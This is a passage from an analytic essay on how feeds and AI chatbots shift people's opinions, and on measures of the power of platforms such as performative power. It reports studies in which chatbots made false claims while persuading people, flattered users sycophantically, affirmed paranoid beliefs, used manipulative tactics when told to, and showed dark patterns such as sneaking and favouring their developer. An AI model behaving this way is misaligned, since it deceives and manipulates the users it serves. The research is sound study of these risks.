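Recent work on AI tends to agree that the cause of a change matters, but it has not settled how to identify good causes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow some shifts in a person's moral judgements and ignore others. If the person's later answers come from careful thought, the system should give them more weight. If the person has stopped considering all the available information, it may be right to ignore the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classifies real chatbot use and includes a category for cases where the AI changes a user's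 sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect their "authentic values". One sign, which a grader can look for in a conversation, is that the user adopts a confident moral verdict without thinking about it. But deciding which values are authentic raises the same problem of telling good changes from bad ones, and a drift over two years might not show in any single conversation.

Kanwal and Tran combine several standards to limit how a system may pursue a user's well-being. She must endorse the outcome based on her final preferences. That standard alone would encourage the company to manufacture her approval, so they add that the system may not make her factual beliefs less accurate or move her preferences too far from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention. The proposal is a formal sketch without experiments, and it doesn't specify how to measure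 preferences or where to set the limits.

Kanwal and Tran describe part of their cap on preference change as a limit on speed, but their formula measures the distance from the baseline at each step. The difference matters for slow drift. If the woman would have stayed at 0.90 without the assistant, a cap of 0.05 on that distance stops the company in week 6. A cap of 0.05 on the change from one week to the next would never stop it, since she never moves by more than 0.009 in a week. The baseline is still a problem, because Kanwal and Tran accept that minimal intervention is the wrong comparison when a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction.

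A check of this kind could allow the change but have the assistant show the woman what she used to read and ask whether she wants to continue. After three months, she would still pick politics about 79% of the time and share most of her original concerns. If the company waited two years to ask, she would answer as someone who picks politics less than a third of the time.

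## What experiments show about how far technologies move people

How soon the company would need to ask the woman depends on how fast an assistant can change a real reader. Her slide from 0.90 to 0.32 is invented, and we can't learn from arguments about autonomy or legitimacy whether anything like it happens. The rival views also depend on different findings. The sceptic's case is strongest if feeds and chatbots hardly move people, or if the effects soon wear off. Structural theorists need evidence of lasting changes in what people want. For legitimacy theorists, effects too small to matter to any one person are enough, provided they reach a great many people. Republicans need the least, only evidence that the power exists.

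The best evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people different feeds or chatbots and compare the groups. If the groups are large, a difference between them probably comes from the technology rather than from the kind of people who choose to use it.

### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe the results, published in 2023, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. The political content these users saw changed substantially and they engaged less with the platforms, but the academics detected no change in their political attitudes or in how polarised they were. Related trials, including one that changed how much people saw from like-minded sources,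 also found no effect on attitudes.

These trials took an algorithm away from people who were already using it, and the lack of any difference strongly supports sceptics of its influence. But removing the algorithm would also make no difference if it had changed people's views earlier and the change had lasted.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid active American users to keep a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Before it began, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others, while the rest kept the feed they already had.

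Among about 1,200 people who had started with the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. About 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of the others. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. The direction is unsurprising, because the algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal ones only 3% more common. Neither the party people identified with nor their feelings about the two parties changed detectably.

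Among the roughly 3,760 people who started with the algorithm, switching it off changed the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain.

The experiment did not directly test whether the algorithm's effect survives its removal, because nobody in it had the algorithm switched on and then off. One group gained the algorithm and another lost it, and the researchers don't know what the second group believed before first using it. Choosing the chronological feed took a deliberate step, so its users may care more about controlling what they see and may react differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits could contribute to it.

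The better evidence for a lasting effect comes from which accounts people followed. Among the 2,387 participants for whom the researchers had this information, those who had the algorithm switched on were more likely to follow conservative political activists afterwards. The researchers found that in a chronological feed, these people would see a share of posts from conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than people who had never switched, an increase of about 60%. Someone who went back to the chronological feed would therefore still see many posts from accounts the algorithm had led them to follow.

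These users pressed "follow" themselves and can unfollow whenever they like. A structural theorist would expect few of them to do so, since people rarely undo a choice they have come to agree with. Easy exit is therefore a limited safeguard. A user could leave X's algorithm with a click, but part of its influence would remain because she would still be following the accounts it had led her to.

X's algorithm also did something close to what the reading assistant does. It made posts from entertainment accounts about a fifth more common and posts from news organisations 58% less common. After seven weeks, people who had switched to it followed news outlets and entertainers in much the same proportions as people who had not. This is weak evidence against the idea that such a feed quickly destroys people's interest in news, because people can follow an outlet for years without reading it.

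### Changing what the ranking promotes

A feed's effect on people may depend more on what its algorithm promotes than on whether it has one. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X completed the study. Each installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model to identify these posts.

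The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved these posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while a comparison group in each experiment kept its normal feed. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

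These effects are small, and their plausible sizes range from almost zero to more than four degrees. Piccardi and colleagues point out that Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by a similar amount. The comparison shows that two degrees is not trivial for a country, but it overstates the experiment's result, because the national change has lasted, whereas the researchers measured theirs the day after the week ended and do not know whether it was still there a month later. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling the calmer feed, but this difference had gone by the final survey.

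About three-quarters of the participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience. So a ranking can change how people feel about their fellow citizens without most users noticing, which fits the hidden-influence account of manipulation.

The experiment also supports Hamilton's argument about the unused power of feeds with evidence it had lacked. A university team changed people's feelings from outside the company, and X, which controls the whole feed, can presumably do at least as much. Still, the experiment suggests that this power is modest, and its participants were partisans who saw a fair amount of politics during an election campaign.

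Gauthier and colleagues found no change in feelings towards the parties, but Piccardi and colleagues found one. The two results are compatible because X's algorithm changes many things at once, while the extension Piccardi and colleagues used changed only the posts most likely to cause hostility.

### What a chatbot can argue people into

Conversation moves people further than feeds do, at least at first. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after.

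Conversations with the chatbot moved people by an average of 9.4 points across its versions, compared with a group that had no such conversation. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved them by nearly 12 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

Tailoring an AI's arguments to what it knew about each person, a method of persuasion many critics fear, added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. The researchers tried this in several ways, such as giving the model a person's own explanation of her views. Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, but extra training aimed at persuasion could matter more. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values.

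So far this sounds like rational persuasion, to which few philosophers object, but the most persuasive settings also produced more falsehoods. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot built for maximum persuasion would move people by about 16 points and get almost 30% of its claims wrong. The errors themselves do not seem to persuade people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. A model pressed to make many claims seems to make more false ones along with the true ones.

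In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared chatbots with people who are good at arguing. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Three of the experiments measured attitudes on ten British policy questions. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

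| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved, compared with an unrelated chat | Further points moved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an earlier persuasion contest | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual persuader did better than the AI's average.

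The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very well. The researchers can't say whether each claim helps a little, whether more claims make it likelier that one will persuade someone, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

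People were bad at spotting the false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. This is a problem for the idea that a chatbot which gives reasons leaves its listener free to weigh them. She cannot weigh them if she cannot tell which are true and the next 300 words arrive before she has thought about the last. The case resembles the assistant that gave its user ten arguments against a school tax and two in favour, except that here the whole exchange takes a quarter of an hour.

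These numbers don't show how much chatbots sway the public, because the researchers paid people to sit through political arguments that they could ordinarily leave. Both groups of researchers say that getting people to hold such conversations voluntarily may be the main obstacle to persuasion. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they wrote to, so a chatbot that is more persuasive than a stranger may still be less persuasive than a trusted friend.

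### How much is left months later

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

In the later study's longer follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked participants in the three attitude experiments for their views, five to ten months after they had talked to a persuader. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, so its results deserve somewhat less confidence.

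Sceptics and their opponents can both use this result. About 85% of the effect disappeared, so it is wrong to say that a chatbot permanently rewrites people's opinions in one sitting. But it is surprising that any effect remained ten months after a single conversation with a stranger. A legitimacy theorist would point out that a shift of nearly two points across a whole electorate could matter in a close vote. That is possible, but a two-point rise in average agreement does not mean that 2% of voters changed sides, since most of the people who moved may have stayed on the same side.

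These studies tested one conversation on each issue, whereas people talk to assistants every day. Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of any shift is left a month later. If she has a similar conversation every month, her total shift will be 14 points after the second (10 new points plus 4 left over) and 15.6 after the third. Under these assumptions, repeated persuasion would move her further than a single conversation, but the shift would level off at about 16.7 points, where she loses as much between conversations as each new one adds.

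The shift doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate. If people lost 60% of what was left every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet about 15% did in the later study. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of a shift fades quickly and a small part lasts. That lasting part could build up. If 1.5 of every 10 points never faded, twelve monthly conversations would leave 18 points behind, provided the twelfth worked as well as the first. It probably wouldn't, because by then she would have heard most of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

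An influence is also more likely to last if it changes what a person encounters next. The effect of a chatbot's argument about housing policy fades partly because people go on to think about other things. The X users who followed new activists kept getting posts from them, and the reading assistant is more like X in this respect.

### Influence that nobody asked for

People in a persuasion experiment at least know that they are discussing politics. But when someone asks for help with her writing, any change in her opinions is a side effect of that help.

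Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text as they wrote, which the researchers had set up to argue mostly that social media is good or mostly that it is bad. Independent judges then read the posts, and the writers filled in a survey about their own views. The assistant shifted both the posts and the survey answers toward the view it argued for.

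Laziness could explain the change in the posts, since accepting a suggestion is easier than thinking of a sentence. It is less likely to explain the survey result, because the assistant was no longer completing people's sentences. People may have found the suggestions convincing, or they may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just written. They answered the survey straight after the task, so we don't know from this experiment whether they still held the new opinion a week later. The experiment also covered only one topic, on which many people may not have had firm views.

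*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises other experiments in which suggestions from writing assistants changed what people wrote. People wrote more favourable reviews when the suggestions were favourable, and Indian writers working with an AI described Indian festivals in more generic or exotic terms. Longer suggestions may have more influence than short ones. But the paper also notes that some attitudes, such as implicit biases, are hard to change for more than a short time, so we shouldn't assume that every slanted suggestion changes what people believe.

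A model can have a political slant that nobody planned. *IssueBench* (2025) describes a test of how models write about 212 political issues when a user asks for an essay, an article or a song without asking for an opinion. Its roughly 2.5 million prompts combine these issues with requests from real users. The models had very similar biases on the vast majority of issues. The test did not measure any effect on readers, but it is relevant to the sceptic's hope that rival influences will cancel out. If several companies' assistants lean the same way, switching between them will not expose a writer to the other side.

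Flattery is another influence that people don't ask for, though they may welcome it. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with or praises its users too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

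The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half the chatbots were designed to be sycophantic. People who talked to these rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. These effects of a single conversation are large compared with those in the feed experiments, though the scales are not directly comparable.

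The experiment compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that was readier to disagree, so it doesn't show how far either moved people from what they would have thought on their own. Part of the difference in results might come from the second chatbot making people humbler. This hardly matters to a developer, who has to release one sort of chatbot or the other, but it does matter to anyone who wants to claim that flattery corrupted an otherwise sound judgement.

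The participants trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its answers as about 9% better and said they were more willing to use it again. This gives companies a reason to supply flattery, and training on users' ratings may increase it. But stated willingness to return doesn't show that people come to rely on a flattering chatbot. To show that, researchers would have to watch what people do over many weeks.

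### What people do afterwards

Most of these experiments measured what people said on a survey, which may not match what they do. Someone's opinion of a housing policy can shift by ten points without their ever acting on it, and a person who says she won't apologise may apologise the next morning.

A few results do concern behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus after a conversation and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. An AI competed for donations with 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years fundraising for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by about 21p. So the AI's advantage extended beyond opinions. But the sum was small and the money was a windfall. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither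 the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

On X, the clearest change in behaviour was in which accounts people followed. Piccardi and colleagues found that reranking hostile posts did not detectably change how long people spent on the site or how often they shared and liked posts. They conclude that a platform could show less hostile content without losing much business. The result also implies that a company looking only at its usage figures would not see that its users' feelings had changed.

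Larger interventions may affect votes. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments in which people stopped using Facebook. In 2018, stopping reduced political polarisation. In 2020, it seemed to reduce support for Trump, though that result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform removes the accounts people follow as well as the algorithm, which may be why it had effects that changing the feed did not.

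Experiments create the situations they study, so researchers have to look at real conversations to find out what happens when people use an assistant for their own reasons. *Who's in Charge?* reports on 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, and a version of Claude graded the conversations. Outsiders could not have studied these conversations without Anthropic, but the company has an interest in the findings.

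The grader looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, make their moral judgements less their own, or lead them to act against their values. It rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

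In some of the worst examples, Claude told people they were right to think relatives or government agencies were following them. In others, people asked it 50 or 100 times in one conversation what to say to a romantic partner, sent its messages nearly word for word, and immediately asked for the next one. This looks like dependence, at least during the conversation.

These ratings measure the potential for harm, and evidence of actual harm was rarer. About one conversation in 2,000 contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. About one in 5,500 contained signs, such as regret over a message Claude had written, that a user had acted against their own values. The true figures may well be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always mention it in the conversation. The grading is also somewhat imprecise. The grader came within one level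 of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a difference of one level can mean rating a mild case as moderate.

Sceptics can fairly say that this doesn't show a population under a machine's control, since most people were getting help with code or other ordinary tasks. Legitimacy theorists will point to the total number of cases instead. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a popular chatbot, 0.076% comes to 76,000 conversations a day. Both are right about the numbers, but they disagree about whether a rare harm becomes a different kind of problem when one company is responsible for every case.

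The study found no confirmed case in which Claude had changed a user's values. Value change is the most relevant category for the reading assistant, but the finding means little because a slow change would leave few signs in any single conversation.

The researchers found that the share of user-rated conversations with at least a moderate risk rose from late 2024 to late 2025, especially after May 2025. People may have been handing over more of their judgement to Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Conversations with at least a moderate risk also got more approval than average, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found about flattery.

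### From weeks to years

The longest of these experiments kept people on a feed for seven weeks, and the longest follow-up came ten months after a conversation of about 15 minutes. The woman used her assistant for two years, longer than any of these experiments tracked people.

We can compare her with an invented neighbour, whose chance of picking a political story also starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.009 in the first week. Each later loss is 9% smaller than the one before, so the neighbour's chance levels off at 0.80. After seven weeks, the woman is at 0.84 and her neighbour is at 0.85. At that point, an experiment with 600 people in each group, about the size of the groups that did and did not switch to X's algorithm, could detect the change in both kinds of reader but not the difference between them. After two years, the woman is at 0.32 and her neighbour is still at 0.80.

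A sceptic who expects people to settle down like the neighbour and a critic who expects them to keep drifting can therefore both accept every experiment described here. Neither can extrapolate from seven weeks to two years without assuming an answer. The sceptic has some support because effects faded after a conversation, and the critic has some because people kept following the accounts, but neither finding comes from a study of how people slowly lose an interest.

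A longer experiment would help, but keeping thousands of people on an assigned feed for two years would be hard, and the company could change its algorithm during that time without telling anyone. Even a longer experiment would miss any change in shared norms that had reached both groups, because it only compares one group with the other.

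## How to measure power that does not coerce

An experiment that ran for two years would still show only what one ranking did to its users. The company could have chosen other rankings, and some of them might have changed people far more. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, but the company could presumably have favoured liberal or non-political ones. Researchers who find a small effect therefore can't tell whether the company is unable to change people much or is able to and hasn't tried, and that difference is important if unused power matters.

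### Performative power

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed a measure of the power of firms that run algorithmic systems such as video sites. A firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause in its users' behaviour by any action open to it. The name comes from the idea that a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. For example, if a site puts a video first because it is predicted to be popular, that placement helps make it popular.

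The formula is:

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

- P is the firm's performative power.
- U is the set of users, u is any one of them, and |U| is how many there are.
- F is the set of actions open to the firm at a given time, and f is any one of them.
- z(u) is whatever we want to know about user u as things stand, such as which result she picks.
- z_f(u) is the same fact about her if the firm took action f.
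- dist is a rule for how far apart the two are.
- E is the expected value, which averages over chance.
- Σ adds up the results for all users, and sup picks out the action with the largest average (strictly, the smallest number that no action exceeds).

Suppose 1,000 people type the same query into a search engine. Swapping the top two results would change the choices of 300 of them, and hiding the first result would change the choices of 450. If we set the distance at 1 for a person whose choice changes and 0 for everyone else, the average distance is 0.30 for swapping and 0.45 for hiding. If the firm has no other actions available, its performative power is the larger average, 0.45, even if it never takes either action.

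Suppose a regulator bans hiding results and enforces the ban. This removes hiding from F, and the firm's power falls from 0.45 to 0.30. If nobody enforced the ban, the firm could still hide results, so its power would stay at 0.45. A promise the firm could break whenever it liked would also leave its power unchanged, which is what republican theorists say about self-imposed limits.

What the number measures depends on what the investigator includes in F. Swapping leaves every option on the page, but hiding a result comes close to removing an option, so to measure only the power to steer people among open options, we would leave hiding out of F from the start. The result would then be 0.30 with or without the ban.

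Personalisation can increase a firm's power. Suppose that 200 of a news service's 1,000 readers would switch to a celebrity story if it came first, and a different 200 would switch to a sports story. If the service has to show everyone the same list, it can move only 200 readers, so its power is 0.20. If it can show each group its own list, it can move all 400, and its power rises to 0.40. Hardt and colleagues prove, for a simple market model, that a firm has the most power when it can treat every user differently.

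Investigators cannot test every action a firm could take, so they measure the effect of one and treat it as a minimum for the firm's power. Hardt and colleagues do this with an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per appearance, so the search firm's power over those clicks is at least that large. This is an increase of about a fifth, since advertisements in the second slot got about 0.023 clicks per appearance. The calculation assumes that what one person sees does not affect what another person does, which is less plausible for news that people discuss with their neighbours.

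The formula also doesn't specify how long to wait before measuring. Suppose the woman with the reading assistant would have stayed at a 0.90 chance of picking a political story if the list had been in date order, and every other user would respond to the company's ranking as she did. An investigator would then put the company's power at 0.009 or more after one week and at least 0.58 after two years.

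### When a firm gains by steering

A firm that depends on predicting people can improve its predictions by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict. For instance, a video site might reward channels for consistency so that it can forecast their audiences better. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power limits how much more it can gain by steering people than by learning about them. A firm with very little of this power therefore has little reason to steer people.

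They also study how competition affects power. In their model, people adapt to a firm's predictions because they want something from it, as when a video maker changes the length of her videos to rank higher. She won't adapt if the burden outweighs what she gains by using that firm instead of an alternative. If two firms offer perfect substitutes and people always choose the better deal, each firm's power can fall to zero.

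This result is less reassuring about the reading assistant, because the people in the model know what they want and work out the easiest way to get it. A rival service protects them because they will switch to it when it suits them better, but it may not protect the woman in the same way, because her assistant changed what suited her.

### An experiment on search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in an experiment. Their question came from a European competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own comparison shopping service in search results. Much of the argument in that case was about how many clicks Google could redirect by rearranging a page.

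The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results before the user saw them. It picked an arrangement at random for each new search, took about 40 milliseconds to apply it, and recorded which position the user clicked but not the search terms. Eighty-five people used it over five months from September 2023. After discarding each person's first four days and other unsuitable data, the researchers had 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

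Google's first choice got 43% of clicks in its usual place but only 24% when researchers swapped it with the second result. When they swapped it with the third, it lost 27 percentage points, more than half its clicks. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. But position wasn't the only factor, because Google's first choice got more clicks at the top than the results the researchers moved there.

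Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. The first result received 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down one place on a page with both than when it stayed first on a page with neither. That figure covers only the 3.2% of searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then estimate how much of another business's traffic Google could redirect. They suppose that a comparison shopping site gets 80% of its referrals from Google, and that 70% of those come when it is among the top two results. If the site loses about 53% of its clicks in those positions when Google rearranges the results, Google could redirect about 30% of its traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). A site that got only a tenth of its visitors from Google would lose less than 4%, so the power of a ranking depends heavily on how much people use other routes to reach a site.

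The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. The effect looked even larger on Bing, but that finding rests on only about 600 searches. A more serious limitation for gradual influence is that the experiment could not detect an effect that builds up from one search to another. The researchers tried different arrangements of results on the same person, assuming that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect what she does in the next, which is reasonable for someone looking for a plumber.

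A large effect on clicks also doesn't imply a large effect on opinions. The trials of political feeds changed what people saw but found small changes in attitudes or none. So a company may have high performative power over what its users open and low power over what they think, and it is misleading to quote a figure without saying which outcome it measures.

### What the number leaves out

Suppose a maths teacher has 30 pupils, and 27 of them answer a test question differently because of her lessons. Her performative power over that answer is at least 0.90, twice that of the search engine in the example above. Hardt and colleagues stress that power is different from harm, and they treat a high score as a reason to investigate.

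A platform affects more people than the teacher does, but taking an average removes this difference. The company in the referendum example defeated a tax by switching 10,000 votes out of ten million, yet its performative power was only 0.001. A legitimacy theorist would want to multiply the average by the number of users and compare the result with the expected margin of the vote.

Performative power also leaves out how the influence works and what people can do about it. Investigators could observe five more features, each relevant to at least one of the rival views.

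| Feature | What an investigator could do | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Covertness | Ask users what the system is trying to achieve, and compare their answers with its real target | Philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence |
| Reversibility | Switch the influence on, then off, and see how far people return to where they were | Structural theorists, who look at what people want once a power weakens |
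| Exit cost | Find out how much money people would need to be paid to move to a similar service | Republicans who follow Lovett's 2010 account, and sceptics |
| Control by those affected | Record what happens to the ranking when users complain, vote or appeal | Republicans, legitimacy theorists and sceptics |
| Endorsement | Show people how their choices have changed, and ask whether they want to continue | Anyone who judges a change by the person's own standards |

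The teacher scores low on covertness, since her pupils know what she is trying to teach them. The family also has some control, because parents can complain to the school. But changing schools is hard, and most of her pupils couldn't unlearn long division. Difficulty leaving and lasting effects are therefore not signs of wrongdoing on their own, but they make it more important that somebody can check how she uses her position.

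Covertness is probably the easiest feature to measure, but measuring it takes more than one question. Piccardi and colleagues, for example, asked whether people had noticed the extension affecting their experience. Someone might notice a change in her feed without knowing its purpose, or know the purpose and miss its effect on her. She might also know the purpose and still be influenced, like the woman who saw the advertisements for baby products.

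To measure reversibility, researchers would need a group of people who get an algorithm and then lose it. The study of X's feed had no such group. Researchers could then report the share of the effect that remains. If an algorithm moves people by 10 points and 4 points remain three months after it stops, the share is 40%. Foucault's question of whether people can reverse a power relation belongs with measures of control instead.

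The money a person would want for leaving a service is an imperfect measure of her exit cost, because it also reflects how much she likes the service. The woman with the assistant might ask for more after two years than at the start, partly because it has taught her to enjoy what it offers. An investigator could separate her liking for the assistant from the difficulty of leaving it by also counting practical losses, such as the hours she would spend moving her saved articles and training a new assistant.

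To measure control, researchers could have a random group of users ask for more council news, then check whether their lists change and stay changed. But a company that grants every request may still be free to refuse the next one. A republican would also want to read the contract and the relevant law, because usage data cannot show whether the company has to comply.

Endorsement is the hardest to interpret, since an influence can produce the approval that seems to justify it. One way to check would be to randomly assign users to see their record after either three months or two years. If far more people approve in the two-year group, the ranking may have changed the standards they judge it by, although some may have come to know the new material better.

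Combining the five results into one score would be a mistake. A service might be easy to leave but completely covert, and in an average the first result would offset the second. The score would then hide the fact that people could leave but have no idea why they might want to.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Researchers can also test an AI model directly by giving it an aim and watching how it pursues that aim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies by Google DeepMind of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics separately from how often people changed their minds or behaviour.

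The studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants first rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then talked to the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read cards that argued for one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both versions of the test. They told it to use specific manipulative tactics in one version, and not to deceive people or invent misinformation in the other. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by donating part of their bonus to what they thought was a campaign group.

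Another AI model checked each response in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false claims of urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had told the responding model to use them, and in 8.8% when they had not.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more success. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, but the researchers detected no difference between the versions. On investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing their views or getting them to stake a bonus. On health, the version told to manipulate reversed more views than the other version or the cards. The version not told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening views.

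Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned others or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

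On public policy, then, the first version would seem more than three times as manipulative if a developer counted tactics, but little different if they counted changed minds. Both are worth measuring. If manipulation wrongs a person by the way it treats her, a failed attempt can wrong her too. But someone worried about a referendum needs to know how many people changed their minds, and a model that uses few of the eight tactics may still be very persuasive.

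The studies have several limitations:

- Both versions had a hidden goal, so 8.8% is not an estimate of how often the model manipulates people in ordinary use.
- Honest persuasion could also change people's views, so not every success was due to manipulation.
- The cards were one-sided too. In the health studies they were unusually persuasive, which may be partly why the model did poorly by comparison.
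- Participants in India often responded differently from those in Britain and the United States, so results from one country may not hold in another.

The version of the model told to manipulate resembles one action in the formula for performative power. The model can have at least as much effect as this version did, and other instructions, or training aimed at persuasion, might increase that effect.

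Rankings of models may also depend heavily on the task. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to tasks that a model carries out as an agent. They ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each setting. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the orders match and about 0 means they are unrelated. A model that manipulated less than the others in one setting was therefore hardly any more likely to do so in another.

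The causes also differed. The models' instructions and binding incentives mattered most when they had a reason to misrepresent what they were going to do, and task difficulty did when they had a reason to misrepresent facts. Zaman and colleagues measured how often models manipulate, but not how many people the models would have influenced.

### Benchmarks for chatbots

It is much cheaper to test a chatbot with a fixed set of prompts than to recruit ten thousand people. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote 660 prompts, with help from language models, to see whether chatbots would show "dark patterns". The term usually refers to designs that manipulate users against their intentions, often for profit. The researchers looked for six kinds:

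- favouring the developer's own products
- fostering a false sense of friendship to keep people using the service
- flattering users or reinforcing their views dishonestly
- claiming to be human or to have feelings
- producing harmful material
- "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

DarkBench tested 14 models from five companies and used three of them to judge all the answers. Dark patterns appeared in 48% of cases on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and flattery the least common, at 13%.

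These figures do not mean that chatbots manipulate people half the time, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke dark patterns, took only one answer to each, and tested models that developers have since replaced. The AI judges were not perfectly neutral either. Gemini, for instance, found less bias towards the developer's own products in the Gemini models than the other two judges did.

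The choice of categories also affects how models compare. A chatbot that agrees to help a user commit a crime may do harm without manipulating her. Leaving out the harmful material category would lower the overall average only from 48% to about 47%, but it would shrink the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus from 22 percentage points to about 12.

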